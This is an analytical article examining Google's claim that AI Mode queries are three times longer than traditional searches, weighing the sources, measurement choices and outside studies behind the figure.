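# Google's claim that AI search queries are three times longer

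## What Google told advertisers and which searches it described

In October 2026, Shivani Mohan, who leads data science and user research for Google Search, said on a Google podcast for advertisers that search queries had become three times longer and that one search in six used voice, images or video. The wording of searches matters to advertisers because they have long chosen words and phrases for their ads, which can appear when someone's search matches. If people now ask long questions, a list of short phrases is a poorer guide to what they will enter. Google runs several kinds of search, and how far this change has gone depends on which ones it measured.

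### How people search on Google

A query is the text, speech or image that a person submits to a search engine at one time. Traditional Google search returns mainly a ranked page of links, and people learned to write clipped queries for it. Someone who wants to get fit without running might enter "workout without cardio". In advertising, a keyword is a word or phrase that an advertiser, such as a dumbbell maker, chooses so that its ads can appear on matching searches.

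Google has since added two products that answer in prose. AI Overviews are AI-written summaries that appear on the ordinary results page, for queries typed into the same box as before. AI Mode is a conversational search with its own tab, next to Images and Videos. As Luis Rijo (2026) describes in *Explaining AI Mode*, Google's model writes an answer with links, and the person can then ask more in the same session. To gather material, the model breaks the request into many smaller searches, which it writes itself and runs at once, a technique Google calls query fan-out. Nick Fox, a senior vice president at Google, has said that a single request can produce tens, hundreds or even thousands of these searches. Google built AI Mode for long, comparative requests with several parts, which used to take four or five separate searches, so one would expect long queries there.

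In AI Mode, the person avoiding cardio would write something more like this sample question from Google's May 2026 report *How people are using AI Mode in the U.S.*: "I hate cardio. Give me a routine that avoids it but still works." This question has thirteen words, while the clipped version had three. After reading the answer, the same person might add "make it twenty minutes a day". This is a follow-up query, meaning any query after the first in the same AI Mode conversation. It has only six words, and AI Mode needs the earlier exchange to interpret it.

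AI Mode has grown fast since Google introduced it on 5 March 2025 as an experiment for paying subscribers in the United States. Google opened it to all American users that May. It had 75 million daily users in the third quarter of 2025, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Q3 Report*. PC Gamer's *AI Mode has been a revelation, our biggest upgrade to Search ever* reports that, a year after the American launch, Google put AI Mode at more than 1 billion monthly users and AI Overviews at over 2.5 billion. Comparing AI Mode's daily and monthly counts doesn't give a growth rate, because someone who opens it once a month counts fully in the monthly figure but hardly at all in the daily one.

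User counts are also a poor measure of AI Mode's share of all searches, which can be small even if a billion people use it each month. *Google AI Mode usage jumps 478%, driven by AI Overviews* (Goodwin, 2026) cites an outside estimate that AI Mode accounted for 6.8% of searches in October 2026, based on data from Similarweb, a company that measures web traffic.

The two products have become harder to separate. In the *Q2 2026 earnings call* in July 2026, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai (2026), said that the company had recently combined AI Overviews and AI Mode into one search experience. Someone can type a three-word query, read the summary on the results page and continue in AI Mode. Google noticed the same pattern in shopping, where people often start in traditional search and then click through. Any comparison of "AI Mode queries" with "traditional queries" needs a rule for handling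 sessions that include both.

### The episode of 28 October

Google started the podcast, Ads Decoded, in August 2025. Google's *We're launching the Ads Decoded Podcast* presents it as a way to hear directly from the people who design and build Google Ads, the system businesses use to buy advertising from the company. The host is Ginny Marvin, Google's Ads Product Liaison, whose career has been in paid search and digital advertising. Episodes usually deal with products. On 1 October, for example, a Google product manager recommended that advertisers spend at least $100 a day on one type of campaign.

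The episode with the two figures, "How AI is changing Google Search behavior and what it means for advertisers", was a departure. It ran for 25 minutes and had no product news. The fullest account is again by Rijo (2026), who founded the advertising news site PPC Land. *Google tells advertisers AI search queries now run 3x longer* quotes Marvin telling listeners that they were "getting out of the advertising world and into the organic search world". Organic search means unpaid search results.

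Google published the episode on 28 October 2026. The first trade-press report, *Google’s Ads Decoded Explores How AI Is Changing Search Behavior* (Osmundson, 2026), came out the next day. Rijo's article followed on 1 November, which is why the claim is often dated to November. By 31 October the video had 3,753 views, on a channel with 925,000 subscribers. The view count excludes people who listened in a podcast app, but it is low enough to suggest that many advertisers who know the figures got them second-hand.

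Mohan's job, as described to Marvin, is to lead "the data science and UXR teams" for the consumer side of Google Search (UXR is user experience research). The UXR researchers interview people one-to-one to try to find out why they ask things the way they do. They also watch how people deal with a coach or a mentor, and look for what Search could borrow from those exchanges. The data scientists use logs, the records of what people actually entered and did. A figure for average query length could only come from the logs, so it is much firmer than an impression from interviews, but nobody outside Google can check it.

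Mohan said that query length "has increased 3x" and that "one in every six searches ...", which in Google's usage covers searches made with voice, images or video instead of typed text alone. In its YouTube description of the video, Google wrote that people are "asking 3x longer questions", going back and forth on follow-ups, and searching with voice and images. At the end of the episode, Marvin discussed what this meant for an ad account and said that Google matches ads in its AI products to the AI's answer as well as to the query.

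Rijo complains that neither figure came with a market, a time period or a baseline. The wording makes the length figure even less clear. "Has increased" describes a change over time, as if Google had measured the same thing twice, but "3x longer questions" is a comparison that leaves out what the questions are longer than.

The context supplied some of what Mohan's sentence lacked. Marvin had introduced the subject as the rise of AI Overviews and AI Mode, and people who follow the field filled in the rest. Osmundson's summary attributes the longer queries to AI Mode. The Russian marketing site Sostav, in *Google* (2026), reported the figure on 2 November as a comparison of AI Mode with traditional search. Pichai had made the same comparison on Alphabet's earnings call, held the day the episode was released. Kanchwala reported in *'Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search'* that Pichai said AI Mode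 queries are about three times longer than traditional ones.

The complaint is stronger for the multimodal figure. The phrase "one in every six searches" doesn't indicate a particular product. In its subheading, Sostav applied the figure to all searches, though it noted later in the article that Google's earlier figure was for AI Mode in the United States.

### The report behind the figures

That earlier figure is in the May report with the cardio question. Google released the report on 19 May 2026 to mark a year of AI Mode in the United States, and Mohan announced it. Rijo calls it the most likely origin of both podcast numbers. That is probably right, since Mohan gave the same two figures both times, with the same remarks about follow-ups. Google had already used the figures months earlier in its *Q4 earnings call*, covering the end of 2025, when it said that queries in AI Mode were three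 times longer than traditional searches and that nearly one in six was non-text.

The report runs to 27 pages, most of them top-ten lists of things like trip destinations, certificates people study for and kinds of restaurant. Its tone is promotional, and Google writes on an early page that AI Mode is "expanding the very definition of what’s searchable". But Google presented the two figures more carefully in May than on the podcast, naming the product for both and giving a baseline for query length. It wrote that the average AI Mode query is "triple the length of a traditional search query", and mentioned in the same sentence that both short and long queries were growing in AI Mode. On the next page, it gave the multimodal share as "more than one in six AI Mode searches".

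According to the method note on page 27, all data applies to AI Mode in the United States unless Google says otherwise, and comes from internal Search data, including Google Trends. Trends is a Google service that compares how often people search for different things. It uses a random sample of searches and gives each topic's share of searches, not a count. For this report, Google used Trends data from May 2025, when AI Mode launched in the United States, to April 2026. The AI Mode portion of that data is not on the public Trends site, so outsiders can't repeat the analysis.

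PPC Land (2026) pointed out when the report appeared that patterns outside the United States might differ a good deal, and gave India as an example, where people were already heavy users of Google's image search before AI Mode arrived. AI Mode reached more than 40 countries in October 2025 and nearly 200 after May 2026. An advertiser outside the United States who heard the podcast had no way of knowing that the figures probably described only Americans.

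It's also unclear which dates apply to the two figures. Google gives the period from May 2025 to April 2026 for "keyword and query-specific data", which it took from Trends. It marks several findings in the report as Trends data, such as the growth in planning queries, but not query length or the multimodal share. Those two figures may well come from the other internal data, for which the note gives no period. The average length could describe a single recent month or the whole first year, which are very different sets of searches because the product's queries more than doubled every quarter.

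Google's ten sample AI Mode questions range from 11 words, for one about a retirement account, to 31, for one about what to watch on television. Google picked them to illustrate ten popular topics and didn't present them as typical in length, so they don't show how long an AI Mode query usually is. It published no average word count for either kind of search.

That leaves the length figure with several open questions, and the answers could move it a long way:

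- What is the unit? Google doesn't say whether it counted words, characters or something else.
- Does the average include follow-up queries? The note on method defines them but doesn't say whether they count. They had grown by more than 40% a month on average in the United States, and many could be as short as "make it twenty minutes a day".
- What happens to a photograph with no text, or to a spoken question that runs on?
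- Which traditional searches make up the baseline? They could be searches from the same months or from before AI Mode existed, and they could include or leave out results pages with an AI Overview.

Mohan's "has increased" raises a question the May wording did not, which is whether people's queries have lengthened over time. Answering that requires figures from more than one date. If a person types three words in one search box and nine in another, comparing the two averages will show a tripling even if that person's habits in each box have never changed.

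The main uncertainty about the "one in six" figure is whether it refers to AI Mode searches or all Google searches. The report applies it to AI Mode searches. *How AI Mode is changing the way people search in the U.S.* (Mohan, 2026), the post that announced the report the same day, applies it to "searches in the U.S." On the October earnings call, Pichai gave a higher share for AI Mode, one in five, and counted documents along with voice and images. AI Mode accounts for about 7% of searches in Similarweb's data, so a share of AI Mode searches involves far fewer people than the same share of all Google searches.

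## Query length and what "three times longer" measures

People who study search usually measure query length in words. Google's figure is the average length of an AI Mode query divided by the average length of a traditional search query. Pichai's phrase in Alphabet's *2025 Q4 Earnings Call* (2026), "3x longer", could strictly mean four times as long, because something one time longer is already twice as long. Google's wording in May, "triple the length", is unambiguous. If a traditional query averages four words, an AI Mode query averages 12, not 16.

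Google has published little about what it counted or which queries it included to get the ratio. The main report doesn't give a period for the length figure, but a version of Mohan's May announcement on Google's site for business customers has a source note attributing the figure to internal search data from April 2025 to May 2026. That period starts before AI Mode opened to the public, but the early testers would hardly affect the average. The number of AI Mode queries more than doubled every quarter, so the final quarter alone would supply more than half of them.

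### Words, characters and tokens

The ratio can change considerably depending on whether length is measured in words or characters. Google's sample question about avoiding cardio has 4.3 times as many words as the short search "workout without cardio", but 2.9 times as many characters (64 against 22, counting spaces and full stops).

The gap arises because people who write whole sentences add short words such as "me", "a" and "it". Google lists the most common first words of AI Mode queries as "what", "how", "I", "is" and "can", all of which have four letters or fewer. If that style is typical, the ratio will be higher in words than in characters.

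Google might also have counted tokens, the units that a language model processes, which in text can be words, parts of words or punctuation marks. For typed English, the ratio would probably be about the same in tokens as in words. But a model also turns photographs into tokens, so a photograph with no text has a length in tokens but none in words. Words are also harder to count in Chinese and Japanese, which don't put spaces between them. That hardly matters for an American average, but a worldwide average would need another unit or a rule for splitting the text.

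Words are still the likeliest unit, simply because that is how most people in search marketing talk about length.

Average query length can depend on how Google counts speech and images. 9to5Google's *Google announces 'AI Mode' as a new way to use Search* reports that, from the first day, people with a phone could speak to AI Mode or upload a picture. Transcribed speech may include false starts and polite phrases that people wouldn't type, which make the query longer. A picture with no words lowers the average if Google counts it as a query. Suppose that five people each type 12 words and a sixth uploads only a photograph. If the photograph is left out, the average is 12 words, three times a four-word baseline. If it counts as a query of no words, the average falls to ten, or 2.5 times the baseline. Google classes roughly one in six AI Mode queries as non-text, so this choice could matter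 in practice.

Google's autocomplete also writes part of some queries. If someone types "workout wi" and accepts the suggested ending, the completed query has three words, but the person typed less than two of them. It is unknown whether Google's averages use the completed text. In the launch version of AI Mode, people could also type a query in the ordinary search box and then tap a button for AI Mode. A short query entered this way might count as both a traditional search and an AI Mode query, which would bring the two averages closer together.

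### The average query and the typical one

Average query length can triple while most queries stay the same length. If ten traditional queries have four words each, their mean length is four words. If eight of ten AI Mode queries also have four words, but one has 28 and one has 60, the mean is 12 words, while the median, or middle value, is still four.

| | Ten traditional queries | Ten AI Mode queries, two very long | Ten AI Mode queries, all alike |
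| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lengths in words | 4 each | eight of 4, one of 28, one of 60 | 12 each |
| Mean | 4 | 12 | 12 |
| Median | 4 | 4 | 12 |

Google could truthfully describe either set of AI Mode queries as "triple the length." An advertiser with a list of short phrases would find most of the first set familiar but none of the second. "Average" usually means the mean, but Google hasn't said which kind of average it used, and it hasn't published a median or a breakdown of queries by length.

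Search records contain some extremely long entries, and not all of them come from people. Search Console is Google's free tool for showing site owners which queries brought up their pages. GSC Wizard's *AI Mode Queries in Search Console*, a study that Jan-Willem Bobbink published in October 2026, sorted the queries it recorded for 155 websites into categories, including pasted error messages, test prompts from marketing software, and whole instructions to AI agents that Google had logged as one query. A few of these can shift a mean. For example, ninety-nine queries of four words and one of 404 have a mean of eight words, double the length of all but one of the queries. Google hasn't said whether it removed automated traffic or capped very long entries before it took its average.

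Google's one remark about the spread of query lengths was that both short and long queries were growing in AI Mode. Because AI Mode's queries more than double each quarter, almost any kind of query will grow in number. Suppose AI Mode handles 80 short queries and 20 long ones in one quarter, then 200 queries in the next. Both kinds would grow if the 200 were split into 150 short and 50 long, which would raise the average length, or into 170 short and 30 long, which would lower it.

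On a stricter reading, "growing" means taking a larger share of all AI Mode queries, which is how Google measures growth for individual queries. Short and long queries would then both have gained share while medium-length queries lost it, and the average would describe a length that was becoming less common. But Google's rule covers specific queries, and the remark sounds more like a statement that the numbers of short and long queries are both rising. On either reading, people still enter plenty of short queries in AI Mode.

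### Follow-up queries

Many of the short queries are probably follow-ups, some as brief as "yes please". According to Google's help pages, Search Console counts each follow-up as a new query, so replies like this appear in website owners' reports as if they were searches.

Search Console doesn't label AI Mode, so Bobbink traced it through bare replies such as "yes" and follow-up queries such as "what about salary", which make sense only after an earlier question. Bare replies rose from 5.6 per million impressions in June 2025 to 116 per million in September 2026. (An impression is one appearance of a site in Google's results.) In between, the rate passed 130 in the spring of 2026, fell to 68 in late June and then recovered. Follow-up queries rose from 0.12 to 4.56 per million.

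These rates are tiny, and some of the matches will be wrong because "ja", for instance, means "yes" in German and Dutch but can also be part of a brand name. GSC Wizard sells software for analysing Search Console data, and the 155 sites aren't a representative sample of the web. The study can't show what share of AI Mode queries are one-word replies, but it makes it likely that Google records a growing number of them as separate queries. If Mohan's team used the same counting rule as Search Console, every "yes" lowered the average length of AI Mode queries.

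The size of this reduction depends on how common follow-ups are, and Google has given only partial information about that. Engadget's *AI Mode adds a dedicated search chatbot to Google* reported in March 2025 that, according to Robby Stein, a vice president of product for Google Search, testers asked follow-up questions about a quarter of the time. In February 2026 Pichai said that a "significant portion" of AI Mode queries led to a follow-up question.

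Follow-ups grew by more than 40% a month, according to the May report, which compounds to about 2.7 times per quarter. AI Mode queries as a whole "more than doubled" per quarter, so follow-ups were probably a rising share of the total. Extending this arithmetic much further is risky. If follow-ups began as a quarter of all queries and grew by exactly 40% a month while total queries doubled each quarter, they would make up almost nine-tenths of queries after a year. That seems too high. Stein's "quarter of the time" may have referred to conversations instead of queries, and both growth rates are minimums. An average of monthly rates can also overstate growth. If follow-ups double in one month and fall by 20% in the next, the average monthly growth is 40%, but the total rises to only 1.6 times the original, compared with 1.96 times under steady 40% growth.

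More follow-up questions can lower the average length of AI Mode queries even if opening questions don't get shorter. In the cardio example, the 13-word opening question is 3.3 times as long as a four-word traditional query. Averaging in the six-word follow-up lowers the ratio to 2.4, and three follow-ups of that length would lower it to 1.9.

Google's ratio was three in both February and May 2026, even though follow-ups multiplied in between. Google may leave follow-ups out of the calculation. Opening questions, or the follow-ups themselves, may also have become longer, offsetting any drop in the average from the additional follow-ups. Or the ratio may have changed too little to show in a rounded number.

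### How Google's figure changed between March 2025 and October 2026

Google has compared the length of AI Mode queries with that of traditional ones since the product's first day. In March 2025, Stein said testers' queries were about twice as long on average. Google later gave a higher figure in an undated article for marketers, in which it also said it was starting to bring AI Mode to everyone in the United States. That rollout places the article in May 2025. The article's main advertising news, the arrival of ads in AI Overviews on desktop, also appears in a Google post dated 21 May (Google, 2025).

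| Date | Who said it | Wording | Queries covered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March 2025 | Stein, in Engadget | about twice as long | AI Mode testers |
| May 2025 | Google, to marketers | "two to three times the length of traditional searches" | early AI Mode testers |
| 4 February 2026 | Pichai, on Alphabet's earnings call | "3x longer than traditional searches" | AI Mode, no country given |
| 19 May 2026 | Google's report on AI Mode | "triple the length of a traditional search query" | AI Mode in the United States |
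| 28 October 2026 | Pichai, in Kanchwala | about three times longer than traditional searches | AI Mode, no country given |
| 28 October 2026 | Mohan, in Rijo | "has increased 3x" | not stated |

The multiple seems to rise from two to three in the first year and then stop. Rounding could account for much of this. "About twice" could mean 2.4 and "three times" could mean 2.6, which with a four-word baseline is an increase from 9.6 words to 10.4. Rounding could equally hide a large increase. If the true ratios were 1.6 and 3.4, the same two phrases would still fit, but the average would have more than doubled.

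The users changed as well. 9to5Google described the first public test as aimed at "power users", but there is no evidence on how the testers' queries compared with those of later users. If the testers wrote longer queries, opening the product to the public should have lowered the average, and a rise despite that would suggest that AI Mode queries really did get longer. However, Google may also have changed its method or baseline between statements.

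Mohan's October wording could reflect a new measurement, in which Google compared queries from two dates and found that their length had tripled. Google's page for its podcast *Ads Decoded* advertises a look at "how billions of people search today", a much wider group than Americans using AI Mode.

Mohan was more likely repeating the May figure in looser words. A tripling across all of Google Search would be far bigger news than anything in the earlier statements, yet Pichai gave investors only the usual comparison that day. The multimodal figure also suggests this, since Mohan used May's one in six when Pichai already had a newer figure of one in five, though the newer figure included documents.

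### Counts from outside Google

The best outside count gives a much lower ratio. Yudina and Drozdov (2025), in *Google AI Mode's Early Adoption and SEO Impact*, examined almost 69 million Google sessions for Semrush, a company that sells search-marketing tools. The data came from a clickstream, a record of the pages people visit, in order, and covered desktop computers in the United States from 1 May to 5 July 2025. The average AI Mode query had 7.22 words and the average traditional query had 4.0, a ratio of 1.8.

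Semrush's article ends by recommending its products for tracking how brands appear in AI Mode, so the company gains if marketers think AI Mode matters. That interest would favour a high ratio, so it doesn't explain a low one. The sample is a bigger concern because its AI Mode users were early adopters, some of whom were using AI Mode before Google began opening it to the American public on 20 May. AI Mode accounted for 0.25% of the sessions in early May and a little over 1% by early July, which leaves perhaps a few hundred thousand AI Mode sessions, plenty for a stable average.

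The ratio of 1.8 agrees well with Stein's "about twice". It falls short of the "two to three times" that Google gave in the same month Semrush's data began, and well short of three. Several differences between the counts could be responsible:

- Semrush left out phones, where people are more likely to speak a query than type it.
- Its data ended seven months before Pichai's first "3x". For the average to reach 12 words in that time, AI Mode queries would have had to grow by two-thirds.
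- Google may have used a different unit or a different set of traditional searches.
- Semrush may have counted follow-ups where Google did not.

Follow-ups could explain most of the gap between the 7.22-word average and Google's claim. Yudina and Drozdov found that an AI Mode session had two to three queries on average. If each session was a single conversation, between half and two-thirds of all queries were follow-ups. If, for example, half were follow-ups and these averaged four words, the opening queries would have to average 10.4 words to give 7.22 overall. That is 2.6 times the traditional figure, which Google could round to three. Nobody has published separate averages for opening and follow-up queries, which would test this.

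The session counts suggest that people typed about as much per session in AI Mode as in traditional search, but in fewer, longer queries. Traditional sessions had roughly five queries, about twice as many as AI Mode sessions. At four words per query, that comes to 20 words, compared with 18 for an AI Mode session of two and a half queries averaging 7.22 words. These totals are approximate because they multiply two averages.

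Semrush found an average query length of 7.22 words and concluded that most people were still treating AI Mode like a search engine and giving it short queries. That may be true, but an average can't establish it without the distribution of query lengths. Some of Semrush's users may well have been writing queries as long as the 26-word example Google chose to promote AI Mode, while others typed three words. For the same reason, Google's average can't establish that most people write long queries.

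For comparison, Semrush used its February 2025 study of ChatGPT. Prompts in that study averaged about 23 words with search off and around four with search on, the same as a traditional Google query. AI Mode queries in mid-2025 were much closer in length to ordinary Google queries than to chatbot prompts.

There seems to be no outside count of AI Mode query length from 2026, when Google was saying "three times". The closest evidence comes from advertising records. *AI search activity is nearly invisible in Google Ads search terms reports* (Kerhoas, 2026) found no clear shift toward longer queries in more than 400 Google Ads accounts. Until someone repeats the Semrush count, preferably with phones included, outsiders have only a ratio of 1.8 from the product's first public weeks and can't check Google's later figure.

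Traditional queries also appear to have grown longer, so any comparison over time depends on the baseline year. Craig Silverstein and colleagues (1999), in *Analysis of a Very Large Web Search Engine Query Log*, studied about a billion requests to AltaVista, a leading search engine of the period, from six weeks in 1998. The average query had 2.35 terms. Compared with Semrush's 4.0 words, that suggests ordinary searches grew by about 70% in the 27 years before AI Mode opened to the public, although the two studies covered different search engines and different kinds of users. Semrush's 7.22 words is about three times the AltaVista average.

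## Longer queries in one product versus a change in how people search

Google and Semrush both found that queries are longer in AI Mode than in traditional search, though Semrush found them only 1.8 times as long. These findings don't show that people's queries have grown longer over time. Showing that would require the average length of all Google queries at two dates, which Google hasn't published. That average may have barely changed even if AI Mode queries are as long as Google says.

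### How much AI Mode can raise the overall average

An overall average can rise simply because a part with a high average takes a larger share of the total. This is a mix effect. Suppose traditional queries average L words, AI Mode queries average 3L, and AI Mode handles a share s of all searches. The average over all searches is then:

(1 − s) × L + s × 3L = L × (1 + 2s)

If AI Mode queries are three times as long as traditional ones and make up 10% of searches, the average query is 20% longer than a traditional one, or 4.8 words if the traditional average is four. The overall average would triple only if every search used AI Mode. At Similarweb's estimate of a 6.8% share for October 2026, the increase is 13.6%, about half a word. If AI Mode queries are r times as long and their share of searches is s, the overall average is 1 + (r − 1)s times the traditional one. With Semrush's ratio of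 1.8 and the same 6.8% share, the increase is 5.4%.

Datos, a company that records the browsing of tens of millions of desktop users, puts AI Mode's share much lower, but accounts of its data disagree about whether that is a share of searches or of all web visits. New Zealand's Marketing Association reports that AI Mode went from 0.06% of American desktop search activity in December 2025 to 0.16% in March 2026. Anicca's *The State of Search in 2025* gives the same 0.06% as a share of all web visits. The two readings differ about tenfold, since Datos found that traditional search makes up roughly 10% of desktop activity, according to PPC Land (2026). If the March figure is a share of searches, AI Mode raised the average query length by 0.3%. If it is a share of web visits, AI Mode had about 1.6% of searches and raised the average by about 3%. Including phones could change these estimates a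 good deal. Rand Fishkin, whose firm SparkToro produces the reports with Datos, told PPC Land that the reports miss "the two-thirds of searches that happen on mobile."

The formula compares the average length of all queries with the average length of traditional queries at the same moment. It gives the rise since AI Mode's launch only if traditional queries have kept their old average length, and they may not have, because people can move their long queries to AI Mode. Suppose that before AI Mode existed, 90 of 100 searches had three words and ten had nine, for an average of 3.6. After the launch, people enter the same nine-word queries in AI Mode instead. AI Mode queries now average nine words and traditional queries three, so Google could truthfully announce that AI Mode queries are triple the length. But nobody's queries have become longer, and the average across all 100 is still 3.6.

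Some outside evidence suggests that queries are getting longer. Tubefilter (2026) reports that in Datos's records, queries of six to nine words were growing faster than any other length group. Even so, a fast-growing group can have little effect on the average. If these queries rose from 10% to 13% of the total at the expense of three-word ones, the average would rise by about 0.14 words. Kerhoas found no clear shift in advertisers' records. PPC Land reports that the rate at which Americans on desktops reworded a query and tried again, instead of clicking on a result, held at 15–16% in early 2026. One might expect that rate to fall if people were putting more detail into their first attempt, but its stability is only weak evidence that they weren't.

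### Google's argument that people "search differently"

Google was arguing for a broader change by the day it opened AI Mode to all Americans. Reid (2025), in *AI in Search*, wrote of "a profound shift in how people are using Google Search" since AI Overviews launched a year earlier. Elizabeth Reid heads Google Search. A year later Mohan wrote that people were "searching differently". At its strongest, the argument goes like this:

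1. Google can see what people do. It has logs from a product with more than a billion monthly users, so neither a small sample nor faulty memory can explain the pattern.
2. People write to AI Mode in questions, and "what" and "how" top the list of first words. Over six months, according to Google's May report, queries beginning with "which" grew 40% faster than AI Mode queries overall, and queries about planning grew 80% faster.
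3. They keep going. Follow-up queries have multiplied, and Pichai told investors on Alphabet's February 2026 call that daily AI Mode queries per American user had doubled since launch.
4. Much of this searching is new. Google credits its AI features with lifting total queries to a record, and in October, as Kanchwala reports, Pichai said they were driving the strongest annual query growth in five years.
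5. People therefore used keywords only because search engines required them. Now, as Reid put it in an interview that Michigan Public (2026) carried, they are "asking the question that they really have."

The logs are good evidence of what people typed, but they don't record what people wanted. Google could learn more about that from the interviews Mohan's researchers conduct, but it hasn't published them.

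The question words may reflect a change in how people search, but Google gives no matching list for traditional search, where people also ask questions. Natural Questions, a dataset that Google researchers released in 2019, consists of real questions that people typed into the ordinary search box.

The growth in "which" and planning queries is better evidence because it occurred within AI Mode, so searches moving between products can't by themselves explain it. But it may reflect a change in what people ask about. If AI Mode queries doubled every quarter, they grew by 300% over the six months and planning queries grew by 540%, which would have raised planning's share of the total by 60%, for example from 5% to 8%. Requests for plans tend to include dates, places and preferences, so a larger share of them makes the average AI Mode query longer even if people phrase each kind of request as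 they did before.

It is harder to judge whether the searching is new. Datos found that searches per American Google user fell by 20% over a year, according to Tubefilter, while Google was reporting record search totals. Both figures may be right, because Google's total includes phones and the rest of the world, and may also count every follow-up as a query.

By Stein's account, AI Mode queries were already about twice the traditional length on the first day of public testing. This counts against the idea that people are gradually unlearning keywords, because queries should then have started close to the traditional length and grown from there. Testers can't have picked up a new habit from AI Mode that quickly, though they may have brought one from ChatGPT, which had been around for more than two years. But Semrush found four-word prompts in ChatGPT with search on, which suggests that even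 chatbot users go back to short queries when they think of the task as searching.

Google is right that people have changed how they search, in that they now have two places to search instead of one and write differently in each. But advertisers need to know more specifically whether someone who would once have typed "workout without cardio" now types a sentence for the same need. AI Mode queries could be longer for at least three other reasons.

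### Harder questions go to AI Mode

People may save their complicated questions for AI Mode. Google promotes it for these, and shoppers often reach it from traditional search. Someone might search for "adjustable dumbbells", look at a few prices, and then ask AI Mode which set would suit a small flat and a bad wrist. The second query is longer because the person now wants something more specific, and it would have been longer in traditional search too.

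*The New Shape of Search* (Iannelli and Ai, 2026) found a similar order in chatbot use, with people tending to search first and turn to an assistant once they had looked around. The study covered American and British volunteers who let software record their browsing in February 2026. It included standalone assistants, mainly ChatGPT and Gemini, but not AI Mode. In 18.3% of sessions with an assistant, people visited other websites or searched only before using it, and in 10.5% only afterwards. In the same people's sessions built around ordinary search, the order was reversed, with 9.2% showing other web activity only before the search and 17.9% only after. Iannelli and Ai, who work for the company Scrunch AI, write that their comparison can't separate the effects of assistants from the kinds of needs people bring to them, a problem Google's length comparison shares.

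Some of the harder questions are probably new to search. Search Engine Journal reports Google's view that users are discovering search can handle questions they may not have tried before. That would be a real change in behaviour, but it wouldn't mean that familiar searches had become longer. People would still search for "adjustable dumbbells" as often as before, and a dumbbell maker would also see some long questions that nobody used to ask.

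Other long queries may combine what used to be several searches. A person who types one 12-word query instead of three four-word queries triples their average query length but types the same number of words.

### Google gives AI answers to longer queries

Google decides which searches get an AI Overview, and it shows them more often for longer searches. For *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, Grossman, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran 11,500 queries through Google on 7 and 8 December 2025, simulating a phone in Newark, New Jersey. An AI Overview appeared for 51.5% of the 5,000 queries that best represented real searches. The rate was 94.6% for complex questions taken from Reddit and 17.4% for the kind of keywords people use to shop on Amazon. The rate rose with the number of words in the query, both across all 11,500 queries and within the 5,000 representative ones.

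Phrasing probably also matters. Grossman and colleagues took 1,000 questions and had an AI model rewrite each as keywords on the same topic. The questions produced an AI Overview 86.2% of the time, and the keyword versions 76.5%. But rewriting a question as keywords can also shorten it. For example, "when was the first cell phone call made" has eight words and "first cell phone call" has four. The test therefore doesn't separate the effect of asking a question from the effect of using more words.

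The difference in length between searches that got an AI answer and searches that didn't is therefore partly caused by Google's choices. Suppose that half of 100 queries have three words and half have nine, and that Google shows an AI Overview for 40% of the short ones and 80% of the long ones. The 60 queries with an AI Overview average seven words and the other 40 average 4.5, even though everyone used the same search box.

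Google's "three times" figure is about AI Mode, which people mostly choose for themselves. This explanation therefore applies to it less directly, but could still matter in two ways. First, if Google leaves pages with AI Overviews out of its traditional baseline, the baseline in this example falls from six words to 4.5, and an AI Mode average of 13.5 words becomes three times the baseline instead of 2.25 times. Second, people can enter AI Mode from an AI Overview. If AI Overviews appear more often on long queries, the people who continue to AI Mode will tend to be those who had already typed long queries.

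AI Overviews may also encourage people to write longer queries in the ordinary search box. Google has said that in its biggest markets, AI Overviews drive over 10% growth in the types of queries that show them. This is evidence of changed behaviour outside AI Mode, but the effect on length would be small. In the example, a 10% increase in queries with AI Overviews would raise the overall average from six words to about 6.06.

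### The interface draws out longer text

People might write longer queries just because the page's design encourages it. Experimenters can test this by giving everyone the same thing to look for, so that the questions are equally difficult.

In *Starting Conversations with Search Engines* (2021), Papenmeier, Kern and Hienert asked 139 people to imagine that their laptop had broken the day before and to search for a new one. Each person saw one of four designs: a small search bar, a big search bar, a speech bubble with a direct question, or a chatbot. All four had the same placeholder text, "I'm looking for a laptop that..."

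First queries to the chatbot averaged 11 words, significantly more than in either search bar, and mentioned 84% more product details than those in the small bar. Full sentences made up 43% of these chatbot queries, against 18% for the small bar, 12% for the big bar and 11% for the speech bubble. Only 3% of people gave the chatbot bare keywords such as "windows laptop 8gb RAM", compared with 61% in the small bar. When the chatbot then asked in general terms for more detail, the average reached 21 words.

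About half the participants commented that they weren't used to writing natural language in a search engine. One said, "I wouldn't normally write in full sentences so it didn't feel natural." The chatbot design led many people to write in sentences even though their habits hadn't changed, which is a good reason not to infer new habits from long AI Mode queries. But the study used an imaginary purchase and a dummy results page, so it couldn't show whether the extra effort was worth it.

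Older studies found mixed evidence on which features of a search page lead people to write longer queries. As Papenmeier and colleagues recount, a group led by N. J. Belkin found in 2002 that people wrote longer queries in a box with several lines than in a single-line one. The next year, the group found that a label asking people to describe their problem, with advice that saying more would probably improve the results, drew longer queries than the label "Query terms". In 2013, Elena Agapie and colleagues found that telling people longer queries work better did not change query length, but a coloured halo around the search bar did, at least for a complex search.

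Djoerd Hiemstra and colleagues then tested the halo outside the laboratory, on a website's own search engine. In a 50-day test with 3,506 people, only some of whom got the halo, they couldn't confirm any benefit. They thought the effect might depend on the task and the setting. The same could be true of a chatbot design tested on an imaginary laptop, so the size of its effect may not carry over to Google.

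In *ChatGPT vs. Google*, Xu, Feng and Chen (2023) came closer to the comparison Google makes. They built one tool that looked and worked like ChatGPT and another like Google Search, then randomly assigned 95 Americans to use one or the other for the same three tasks. They report average query lengths without a unit, presumably in words.

| Task | ChatGPT-like tool | Google-like tool | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
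| Find the first woman in space and her age at the time | 13.5 | 9.9 | 1.4 |
| List five websites for booking a particular flight | 18.4 | 6.1 | 3.0 |
| Check three statements from a news article | 80.7 | 19.8 | 4.1 |
| Average of the three tasks | 37.5 | 12.1 | 3.1 |

The overall ratio is close to Google's. Harder questions or a change of habit can't explain it, because people were randomly assigned a tool and given the same tasks. But the match with Google's figure is partly a coincidence, because most of the gap comes from the fact-checking task, where people could paste whole statements into the chatbot. Without that task, the ratio would be about two.

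The table also supports the idea that people take harder questions to AI Mode. Within the Google-like tool, fact-checking queries were 3.2 times as long as queries about flights. Changing only the task or only the tool can triple query length, so we can't tell from Google's ratio what caused it.

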